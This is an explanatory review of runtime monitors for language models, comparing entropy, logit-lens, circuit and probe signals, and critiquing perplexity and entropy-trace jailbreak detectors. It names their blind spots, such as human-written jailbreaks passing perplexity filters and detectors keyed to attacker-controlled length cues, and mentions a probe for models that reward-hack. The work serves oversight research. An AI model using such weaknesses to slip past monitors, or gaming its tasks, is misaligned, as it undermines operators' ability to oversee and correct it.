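# Aggregate statistics or mechanistic circuits as the basis for runtime oversight of language models

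## What a monitor can read while a model runs

A large language model takes text and computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of one. A runtime monitor is a separate system that scores the model's inputs, outputs or internal state during use, and can block a reply, call in a human reviewer or start a second check. Monitors that look inside the model can use two kinds of information, aggregate statistics and circuits. An aggregate statistic is a single number that summarises a set of internal values or output probabilities, such as a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. A circuit is a set of connected internal components that researchers have shown by experiment to carry out a behaviour.

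The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that this matters now because AI agents browse the web, run code and may work in settings such as financial services or critical national infrastructure, and the harm an agent can do grows with its access. AISI concedes that many monitoring techniques are new and that nobody understands their limits well.

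Most current monitoring relies on what a model does and writes, not on its internals. Typically, one AI agent checks another by reading its actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's pre-deployment tests that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Based on these two imperfect proxies, they expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models scale.

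There is a practical reason to read a model's internal state, but the methods are not yet mature. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, lists activations and circuits together as one of five sources of evidence for oversight. In a summary of the report, Taylor wrote that simple classifiers on activations were starting to reach production, while more advanced techniques were not ready for broad safety-critical use.

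### One token through a transformer

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a transformer language model splits the text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for this kind of work, each list has 768 numbers. The list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

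Each layer makes two additions. Its attention heads move information between positions, so that the vector at "is" can pick up something from "capital" and "France". Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately, and often does the work of retrieving facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

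$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Because every step is an addition, the vector after any layer equals the initial vector plus everything the attention heads and MLPs have added so far. This makes it reasonable to ask what each component contributed.

After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the vector (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

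$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The system picks a token, perhaps "Paris", appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

A monitor can read a model at three depths. It can read the final probabilities $p$, which some companies provide to outside customers. It can copy the residual stream $h_\ell$ after any layer, or record the output of a single attention head or MLP unit within a layer. The second and third require access to the running model. Reading doesn't change the computation, since the monitor only copies numbers that the model produces anyway.

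### Entropy, top-token probability, norm and the logit lens

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens. If the model gave one of them a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy would be about 0.24 bits. If it gave each 25%, the entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four options.

Top-token probability, $\max_i p_i$, is a cruder measure of confidence than entropy. It is 0.5 both when a model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and when it gives one token 0.5 and divides the rest equally among three others, but the entropy is 1 bit in the first case and about 1.8 bits in the second.

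The norm of an activation vector is its length, $\lVert h_\ell \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k h_{\ell,k}^2}$. It doesn't depend on the vector's direction, so two activations that point opposite ways and push the model toward quite different answers can have the same norm.

The logit lens applies the model's last step too early. It takes the residual stream at a middle layer and treats it as though it were the final one:

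$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

A monitor can then compute the entropy or top-token probability of $p^{(\ell)}$ to track how the model's apparent confidence changes across layers. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, after finding that GPT-2's middle-layer predictions converge fairly steadily on the final answer. The method needs no training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares it with newer methods that turn activations into sentences and require fine-tuned copies of the model.

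Using the output matrix at layer $\ell$ assumes that all later layers add nothing, which is false. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in one model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some vocabulary items until the very end of the network. *PatchLens* (2026) also points out that the lens reveals information present in an activation, which the model may not use. Later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and something the model does rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

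### What makes a set of components a circuit

Circuit analysis treats a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges carry one component's output to another's input. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so even this small model has an enormous number of possible subgraphs. To call one of them a circuit, researchers must propose a mechanism and confirm it with interventions.

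In one well-studied case, a model is given a sentence like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the likely next word is "Anna". In the proposed mechanism, some attention heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name.

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit with activation patching. *MechRL* (2026) describes a standard version. Researchers run the model on the original sentence and on a corrupted one, then run the original again while overwriting every edge outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run. If the circuit accounts for the model's behavior, the next-token probabilities should barely change. Researchers call such a circuit faithful. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) treat this property as the justification for studying the circuit in place of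 the whole model.

Faithfulness alone is too easy to achieve, because the entire network passes. Researchers therefore also require a circuit to include every component that contributes to the function (completeness) and no others (minimality). These requirements are in tension. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In that study, a set of 79 heads on its own kept about 60% of the model's margin on the task. A set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, which suggests that some of the excluded heads work against the behaviour. This is strong evidence that the 189 heads matter, but they are far more than the handful of parts that the word "circuit" suggests.

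The score also depends on what the researchers substitute for the components they switch off. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports that this choice matters a great deal, and an earlier paper, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), addresses the general problem. A circuit is therefore confirmed only relative to a particular test.

Researchers do all this intervention in the laboratory. During use, a circuit-based monitor only has to read the relevant components and compare their activity with the pattern the researchers established. Some newer methods use transcoders, which are more readable trained substitutes for parts of the model, to map the computation for a single prompt as an attribution graph.

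### The case for each, and for probes

Aggregate statistics take almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed the probabilities and entropy takes one more pass over them. They also require no theory of the task, since the same formula applies to a wrong sum, an invented citation or an attempt to get round the model's safety training.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, make the best argument for monitoring aggregate statistics. A model can learn to produce any text, including text that sounds confident. Entropy is a by-product of the computation, and Mason and Anand argue that under standard training a model cannot adjust it without affecting whether its answers are correct. They asked models from four families how confident they were, then compared correct answers with fabricated ones. Stated confidence was higher for the correct answer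 only 28 to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Per-token entropy distinguished the two correctly 75.7% of the time.

Entropy is a real improvement over asking the model, but a smaller one over simple text-based checks, which it beat by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points when reviewers could verify 10, 20 or 30% of answers. On citations the signal reversed, because models produced invented references with lower entropy than real ones. The argument also depends heavily on the condition "under standard training", since a developer could train against entropy directly.

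An entropy reading of 3 bits shows that a model spread its probability over many options, but not why. One argument for monitoring circuits instead is that an alarm from a circuit identifies a set of components and comes with an account of what they do. If the behaviour runs through those components, monitoring them should also detect it in unfamiliar situations, where entropy may no longer predict error. Barez and colleagues argue that this kind of analysis becomes necessary when outputs hide a model's intent, or when a safety guarantee has to hold beyond the inputs that developers tested.

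Barez and colleagues warn that a known mechanism may be one of several that jointly produce a behaviour, in which case an inactive circuit does not prove that the behaviour is absent. Most discovery methods explain the choice of a single token, while an agent's misconduct may extend over thousands of tokens. Circuit analysis also takes a lot of computation and researchers' time, much of it before the monitor can run.

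Probes are a third option. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one property off an activation, usually with a formula as simple as

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b),$$

where $w$ is a learned direction, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Some researchers skip the fitting and subtract the average activation of good examples from that of bad ones. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a direction that this company found in that way, for models that game their tasks. A probe is nearly as cheap to run as an entropy calculation and aims at a chosen target. It needs labels, however, and it offers no account of how the model produces the behaviour.

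A probe's signal can overlap with the model's output confidence. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) examined probes for the quality of a model's decisions across 14 models. Controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the raw probe signal on average, ranging from 43.8% to 75.8%. A fair comparison therefore has to measure what a probe adds to the numbers a model already outputs, as well as how it scores alone.

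### Four tests, and a number that can mislead

Four criteria apply to all of these monitors. The first is reliability, or whether the score separates bad cases from good ones, including cases unlike those the developers used to fit the monitor. The second is overhead, which includes the computation added to each exchange and the research needed beforehand. The third is whether an engineer can work out why the monitor missed something, and so predict what it will miss next. The fourth is whether the monitor keeps working under optimisation pressure, meaning any process, such as further training or repeated attempts by users, that favours whatever the monitor fails to flag. A fixed test set cannot measure this, because its cases do not change in response to the monitor.

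For reliability, most papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the pair-ranking figure from the entropy study above: the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\big(s(x_{\text{bad}}) > s(x_{\text{good}})\big),$$

with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC requires no choice of alarm threshold and does not depend on how rare the bad cases are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. An operator, unfortunately, has to choose a threshold and live with the rarity.

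Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and flags 1% of the harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1%. It therefore raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. A detector with these rates could easily have an AUROC of about 0.95, which would look excellent in a paper. For half of the alarms to be genuine at the same catch rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or roughly one harmless exchange in 11,000.

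Goodfire cites an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents that covered 481 million transcripts. If nearly all of them were harmless, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate would have raised about 4.8 million false alarms.

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In simulation, covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%. They recorded one internal activation per step and fitted a probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 at layer 16, while a baseline that measured how much the robot's actions varied under small changes to the image scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

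The probe did worse on other measures. The area under the precision-recall curve, which takes into account how many flagged steps are correctly flagged, was only 0.352. AUROC fell to 0.689 on failures caused by a shifted camera image, which were not in the data used to fit the probe. When Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with a normal image, the probe began a new warning 3.32 times per normal episode. Some of those warnings may have been correct, since the robot also failed in 43 of 100 episodes with a normal image. A stricter threshold would reduce false warnings but could miss more failures.

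Even these figures may be too high, because the fitting and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, and the warning count came from the same runs that set the threshold. The 0.972 therefore shows that the probe could separate the steps in hindsight, on episodes very like those it had learned from. It doesn't show whether the probe found a cause of failure or something that merely accompanies failure, such as a poor image. To find out, researchers would have to alter the relevant activations, which Mahato and Ren only recorded, and check whether the robot's actions changed as predicted.

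## What confidence and norm measure, and what they miss

Researchers have identified neurons that help set both entropy and norm, changed those neurons' activity and measured the effect on the output. Mahato and Ren did not carry out this kind of intervention. A neuron here is one unit of an MLP. When active, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Some neurons make a model much less confident while barely affecting which answer it prefers.

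### Same answer, higher entropy

The final normalisation links norm to entropy. In GPT-2 it subtracts the mean of the residual vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so all vectors reach the output matrix with about the same length. If $h$ has $d$ entries with a mean of zero, and $W_U$ absorbs the normalisation's learned weights, the scores are

$$z = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{W_U h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

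Suppose a neuron adds a vector $v$ at right angles to $h$, in a direction that the output matrix maps to almost zero. The numerator hardly changes, but the vector gets longer:

$$z' \approx z \cdot \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2}}.$$

Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, but the gaps between scores narrow and softmax produces flatter probabilities. Raising a model's temperature has the same effect, because this setting divides the scores before the system picks a token.

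If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the entropy is 0.83 nats (one nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). If a neuron then adds a $v$ that is $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as $h$, the total length doubles, so the scores halve to 1, 0.5 and 0. The first token still ranks first, but the probabilities become about 51%, 31% and 19%. The entropy rises to 1.02 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens.

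A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 nats would raise an alarm in the second case but not in the first. If the system always outputs the top token, the two outputs are identical and the alarm is pointless. If it samples, the alarm has some basis, since the top token comes up about half the time instead of two-thirds.

A norm monitor would register the doubling, but it can't distinguish length added in a neglected direction from length that strengthens a particular answer. The logit lens applies the same normalisation at middle layers, so a long component in a neglected direction can also lower the apparent confidence there.

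### Entropy neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) gave the first account of neurons that work this way, in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. Training penalised large weights, so they reasoned that a neuron with very large weights was probably doing something useful. In a replica of GPT-2 Medium, one such neuron in the final layer had less direct influence on the relative scores of tokens than any other neuron in the model. When they raised its activation, the normalisation's divisor grew sharply and entropy rose, but the rank of the correct next token stayed mostly the same. A neuron one layer earlier wrote in nearly the opposite direction and lowered entropy.

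Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that forcing a neuron to a chosen value shows what it can do, but the model may not use it that way on ordinary text. They also found that raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered entropy. This may happen when the residual vector already has a component pointing against $v$, because adding some of $v$ then makes the vector shorter.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism on ordinary text. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, which is $-\ln p$ for the token that actually came next. Then they repeated the measurement with the normalisation's divisor held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much of the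 effect, and in some cases most of it, so these neurons affect the loss largely by changing the divisor.

They also found that GPT-2 Small's entropy neurons write almost exclusively in about a dozen directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. The matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, so its input has 768 independent directions.

One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to be useful to the model because it reduces the loss when the model is confidently wrong, though it slightly increases the loss when the model is right. For example, after the token "Mes" in one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy", and the neuron limited the loss. This is some support for monitoring entropy, since the neuron makes the final probabilities a better guide to error.

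Stolfo and colleagues fed GPT-2 Small 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Entropy dropped on the second pass because the model could copy, but the entropy neuron became more active. Holding the neuron at its first-pass average reduced entropy by up to 70%. In natural text with repeated six-token phrases, the reduction was up to 20%. The neuron's increased activity was triggered by induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and promote whatever followed it. When the researchers switched off the most important of these heads, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. During copying, then, the repetition lowers entropy while the neuron raises it, and a monitor that sees only total entropy can't separate the two effects.

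The normalisation accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma models. The same study also found neurons that change entropy differently, by moving the output towards or away from the frequencies of tokens in ordinary text. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and found largely the same entropy neurons in both versions. These neurons therefore can't explain why the two versions differ in confidence.

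Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the mechanism. They fine-tuned each of the four GPT-2 models while replacing the normalisation's variable divisor with a constant, one layer at a time. The confidence neurons then stopped having an effect. Average loss rose by only about 0.03 to 0.1 on text from which the researchers had filtered tokens missing from the fine-tuning data. On the unfiltered text, the largest model's average loss rose from about 2.4 to 130, although its median loss barely changed. They attribute the increase to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences. That fits the idea of a safety margin against confident mistakes, but removing normalisation changes much else in the model.

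They also found a problem with a common shortcut in circuit analysis, which treats the divisor as fixed when estimating how much a component contributes to the output. For attention heads in the original GPT-2 Small, the shortcut's average error was about half the size of the true effect. A researcher who relied on it would largely miss what entropy neurons do.

### Correcting entropy with a circuit signal

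Copying is common in retrieval-augmented generation, where the model answers from documents supplied to it. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) argue that the conflict between induction heads and entropy neurons causes false alarms in this setting, because a correct answer copied from a document can still have high entropy. When they switched off the five strongest induction heads on examples where those heads were especially active, the entropy neurons became less active. When they switched off the entropy neurons, entropy fell. Both results match the account from GPT-2, in larger models and on a more realistic task.

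The proposed remedy multiplies entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are. This lowers the score when the model is copying from its documents and leaves the entropy reading largely intact otherwise. Both numbers come from the run that produces the answer, so the method needs no second model or further training, though developers must first locate the heads and choose a few settings on validation data.

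On one question-answering set with LLaMA2 7B, the AUROC for spotting unsupported answers rose from 0.65 with plain entropy to 0.72 with corrected entropy. On a summarisation set with the same model, both scored 0.60. Much of the gain may come from adding a second detector rather than from correcting entropy, since the induction-head measure alone reached 0.67 to 0.73 in the four settings where Kuleshova and colleagues tested it. In either case, they used their knowledge of the mechanism to choose which component to measure.

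### How much of a probe's signal is confidence

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, by the independent researcher Thomas Carmichael, found a large overlap between probes and output confidence. Carmichael defines observability as how well a linear probe on a middle layer predicts the model's loss on each token, beyond what top-token probability and activation norm explain.

The procedure starts with text from Wikipedia. For each token $i$, Carmichael computes the loss $\ell_i$, the top-token probability $\hat{p}_i$ and the norm of the activation, then fits

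$$\ell_i = a + b\,\hat{p}_i + c\,\lVert h_i \rVert + \varepsilon_i.$$

A positive $\varepsilon_i$ means that the model did worse on that token than its confidence and norm predicted. The probe learns to predict, from the activation alone, whether $\varepsilon_i$ is positive. On new text, Carmichael then computes the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the actual losses, again controlling for confidence and norm. A confidence monitor can't distinguish between two tokens on which the model was 90% confident, even if the model was right on one and wrong on the other. A probe scores well on this measure only if it can tell such cases apart.

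In GPT-2 Small, the raw correlation between probe score and loss was 0.514. Controlling for confidence (top-token probability) reduced it to 0.289, and also controlling for norm did not change it further. Across 14 models in six families, the two controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation, and confidence accounted for most of that reduction.

Even this figure leaves out part of the overlap, because top-token probability doesn't measure how the remaining probability is spread. When Carmichael added entropy as a third control, GPT-2 Small's correlation fell further, to 0.211. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a larger model from Alibaba, the correlation fell from 0.650 with no controls to 0.240 with the usual two and 0.103 with entropy added, a total drop of about 84%.

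Simple summaries of the middle layers do no better. Carmichael tried four on GPT-2 Small, and none had a useful positive correlation with loss after the controls. The test controls for norm, so the norm and the sum of squared activations had little chance of showing one, but the share of active units and the entropy of the activations themselves could have. The learned direction kept a correlation of 0.282 at the same layer. If a middle layer holds information about errors that confidence misses, a monitor apparently has to be trained to find it.

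Some of this information also seems to be missing from the final layer. Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict loss from the final layer's activations and used its predictions as a further control. This reduced the correlation at GPT-2 Small's best layer by about half, from 0.288 to 0.140. A better predictor might recover more of the information from the final layer, although making the network up to eight times as wide did not help on Qwen 2.5 7B.

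### Some models keep the signal and others lose it

The remaining signal varied greatly between models, and model size alone did not explain the differences. The table gives the correlation after controlling for confidence and norm, then after also controlling for the final-layer predictor. Carmichael treats values of 0.15 or below in the first of these columns as too weak to use.

| Model | Layers / heads per layer | After confidence and norm | After final-layer predictor too |
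|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia 1B | 16 / 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 / 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 / 32 | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 / 24 | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 / 32 | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32 / 32 | 0.313 | 0.156 |

The Pythia models make the fairest comparison, because their developers trained all sizes on the same data with nearly the same procedure. Three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer scored between 0.100 and 0.106. Six other configurations, some smaller and some larger, scored between 0.208 and 0.382. More flexible, nonlinear probes did not fix the low scores.

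The training recipe also matters across model families. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers, heads and residual-stream entries, yet Mistral's score is more than three times as high. Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters all scored between 0.21 and 0.28.

Carmichael also followed two Pythia models through training. Both had a strong signal early on, with correlations of about 0.3, but nearly lost it around step 16,000. The signal recovered in the 1B model, while the 1.4B model finished at 0.106 even though it had become the better predictor of text. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that predicts text well will also be easy to monitor.

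"Architecture determines" is still too strong for this evidence. In Pythia, 24 layers always occur together with 16 heads, so nobody can tell which of them matters, if either does. The signal also varied a lot during training. At step 64,000 the 1.4B model was back at 0.214, above the lowest score in the group of models that kept the signal, and at step 128,000 the 1B model had dipped to 0.206. Most configurations had only one training run, so some of the final differences could depend on when training stopped. It is safer to conclude that a probe's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another, and that developers should measure the signal again after each training run.

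### What the remainder is worth to a monitor

Carmichael measured how many more errors a probe would catch than a confidence monitor alone, which can't be worked out from a correlation of 0.29. The probe and the confidence monitor each flagged 20% of tokens, and a token counted as an error if its loss was above the median. In GPT-2 Small, the errors that only the probe caught made up 14.9% of all errors. For a monitor that flagged tokens at random, the figure would have been 13.0%, because it would flag different tokens from the confidence monitor. The probe's gain over random flagging was therefore 1.9 percentage points. At a flag rate of 10%, it was 2.7 points.

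On three question-answering tests, again with each monitor flagging 20%, the errors that only the same kind of probe caught usually made up 11 to 13% of all wrong answers. Carmichael did not calculate the random baseline for those tests, so the figures don't establish a benefit. An operator would most want a signal other than confidence when a model confidently repeats a common falsehood, but the probe's AUROC on such answers was between 0.499 and 0.568 in three models, which is close to guessing.

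The study has other limits. One researcher did the work, on models with 70 million to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest systems in use. The probes mainly predict the loss on the next token of existing text, not whether an answer is true or an action is safe. A probe for deception or misuse might overlap much less with confidence. The results also depended on the training text. Probes fitted on Wikipedia kept 45 to 75% of their signal on general web text, but in most models probes fitted directly on web text failed.

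Later work on predicting whether a finished piece of code is correct reached a similar result. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in and revise many positions of a text instead of writing strictly from left to right. For DiffuCoder, one such model, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.842, against 0.838 for token entropy. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe did worse than the plain probability of the generated text, 0.677 against 0.703. In these two comparisons, an operator would gain almost nothing by reading activations.

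Question difficulty, like confidence, can inflate a probe's score. If a test mixes easy and hard questions, a probe can score well by recognising the hard ones, without detecting anything about a particular answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for difficulty, answer length and token confidence. With these controls, activations from early in the model's reasoning added little to predictions across different questions, but they could still help separate a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question. That would be more useful for choosing among several drafted answers than for deciding which of a million unrelated exchanges a person should review.

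## Middle-layer entropy as a jailbreak detector

Operators also want to catch jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training. This means detecting a user's intent, and it is less obvious why a model's uncertainty should reveal that. The first detectors to use uncertainty this way, in 2023, relied on the stretches of gibberish in some machine-generated jailbreaks.

### Perplexity filters

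Perplexity measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a prompt of $t$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 1,000 means the model gave the tokens in the prompt a typical probability of about one in 1,000. Entropy instead measures the uncertainty of the model's prediction before the next token is known.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of prompts. Nearly 90% of their machine-generated jailbreaks had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the jailbreaks. Many of these high scores came from very short prompts, especially those containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. They therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and prompt length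 together, which removed most of the false alarms. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated jailbreaks in the test set and none of the 23 that people had written, which read like normal prose.

Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set their perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter let all of those requests through. It caught practically every machine-generated jailbreak, but it also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions on average across five models, or 9% when it checked the text in ten-token windows. Jain and colleagues called the filter "heavy-handed" and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same difficulty.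 Code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic.

### Following entropy along a prompt

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for a signal that doesn't depend on gibberish. They ran prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B and applied the logit lens at eight evenly spaced layers. At each layer, they computed the entropy of the next-token distribution at every position in the prompt, which gave eight sequences of entropy values, or traces, per prompt.

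Two kinds of features each reduce a trace to a single number. Static features, such as the mean and the maximum, measure how high the entropy is. Trend features measure whether it rises or falls along the prompt. The simplest trend feature is monotonicity, the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model (downward in Llama and Qwen).

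In a made-up trace of 5.0, 4.6, 4.8, 4.1, 3.9, 3.5, entropy falls in four of the five steps, so monotonicity is 0.8. If the same values are reordered as 4.1, 4.8, 3.5, 4.6, 3.9, 5.0, the mean is still 4.32 and the maximum is still 5.0, but entropy falls in only two steps, so monotonicity is 0.4.

Kendall's tau compares every pair of positions instead of only neighbours:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in which entropy rises} - \text{pairs in which it falls}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

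The first trace has 15 pairs, of which one rises and 14 fall, so $\tau = -0.87$. For the reordered trace, $\tau = 0.2$.

The tests paired each of three collections of harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) with each of two collections of harmless ones (UltraChat and the harmless part of WildJailbreak), for six pairings. Nikolenko and colleagues also used a third harmless collection, from JailbreakBench, whose prompts resemble harmful requests in subject and wording. The table gives AUROC at a layer about 69% of the way through each model.

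| Feature | Comparison | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean entropy | UltraChat and AdvBench | 0.669 | 0.889 | 0.617 |
| Maximum entropy | UltraChat and AdvBench | 0.762 | 0.809 | 0.584 |
| Kendall's tau | UltraChat and AdvBench | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.808 |
| Monotonicity | UltraChat and AdvBench | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.741 |
| Kendall's tau | Average of six pairings | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
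| Monotonicity | Average of six pairings | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's tau | Harmless look-alikes | 0.351 | 0.417 | 0.320 |
| Monotonicity | Harmless look-alikes | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

The trend features seem to work well on ordinary harmless prompts. Monotonicity is the strongest on Llama and Qwen, while Kendall's tau varies less between models. Mean entropy is useful on Qwen but weak on the other two models.

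The ranking reverses on the look-alikes, with harmless prompts usually scoring as more suspicious than harmful ones. An AUROC of 0.348 means that a random harmful prompt outscored a random harmless one only about 35% of the time. The worst case was StrongREJECT on Llama, with an AUROC of 0.090, where the harmless prompt scored higher in 91% of pairs.

An operator can't fix this by flipping the score, because that would raise the 0.348 to 0.652 but lower the 0.941 on ordinary prompts to 0.059.

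### A signal of form

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects a prompt's structure, not whether it is harmful. They regard the reversal as more a diagnosis than a failure, arguing that most users send routine requests. That is fair for average performance, but the false alarms would fall mainly on people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects, where an operator most needs help telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

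"Structure" is also vague, and prompt length might account for much of it. A model has little context at the start of a text, so its entropy may fall quickly as context builds up. That early fall takes up most of the trace in a ten-token prompt but very little of it in a 200-token prompt. AdvBench requests and the JailbreakBench look-alikes are typically one short sentence, and harmless prompts in the other collections are often longer. A detector of short prompts would therefore do well on the six pairings and fail on the look-alikes. Gemma, where entropy tends to rise in harmful prompts, would need a separate explanation.

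Nobody can settle this from the published results, because Nikolenko and colleagues left comparisons with length, topic and perplexity to future work. Those comparisons matter because detectors can rely on such cues. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) traced part of its detectors' apparent performance to a length cue that the attacker controls. Topic can also mislead. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on an early layer separated two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.866, but separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of only 0.643.

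The appendix to the entropy study gives further reason for caution. For Llama, maximum entropy at the first layer measured scored an average of 0.930 over the six pairings, almost as high as monotonicity at layer 22. The model has barely begun to process the prompt by then, so the entropy depends mostly on which tokens are present. A maximum also tends to be higher when taken over more tokens. The high score therefore seems to reflect a surface property of the test collections, which a much simpler detector could pick up.

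The evidence for the middle layers is also mixed. Mean entropy at the final layer, which needs no logit lens, averaged 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen. These figures may be slightly high, since nothing in the appendix tables falls below 0.5, which suggests that Nikolenko and colleagues scored each feature there in whichever direction worked better. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the claim that static features carry little signal. Monotonicity on Llama was already 0.931 at layer 4 and stayed above 0.92 up to layer 26. Later-middle layers have a clear advantage mainly for Kendall's tau on Llama and for Gemma.

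It is also unclear what the entropy measures. The study's printed formula multiplies the middle-layer activation directly by the output matrix, while the standard logit lens, as *TriLens* (2026) describes it, applies the model's final normalisation first. The printed formula may be shorthand, but if the code also skips that step, activation vectors with larger norms produce larger gaps between scores and therefore lower entropy, so a trend in entropy could partly reflect a trend in norm.

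### From a ranking to a working monitor

The method does not require training the model or a classifier, but a developer still needs labelled prompts to find which direction indicates harm. Nikolenko and colleagues estimated this direction once per model and warn that it may need to be re-estimated if the model is trained further.

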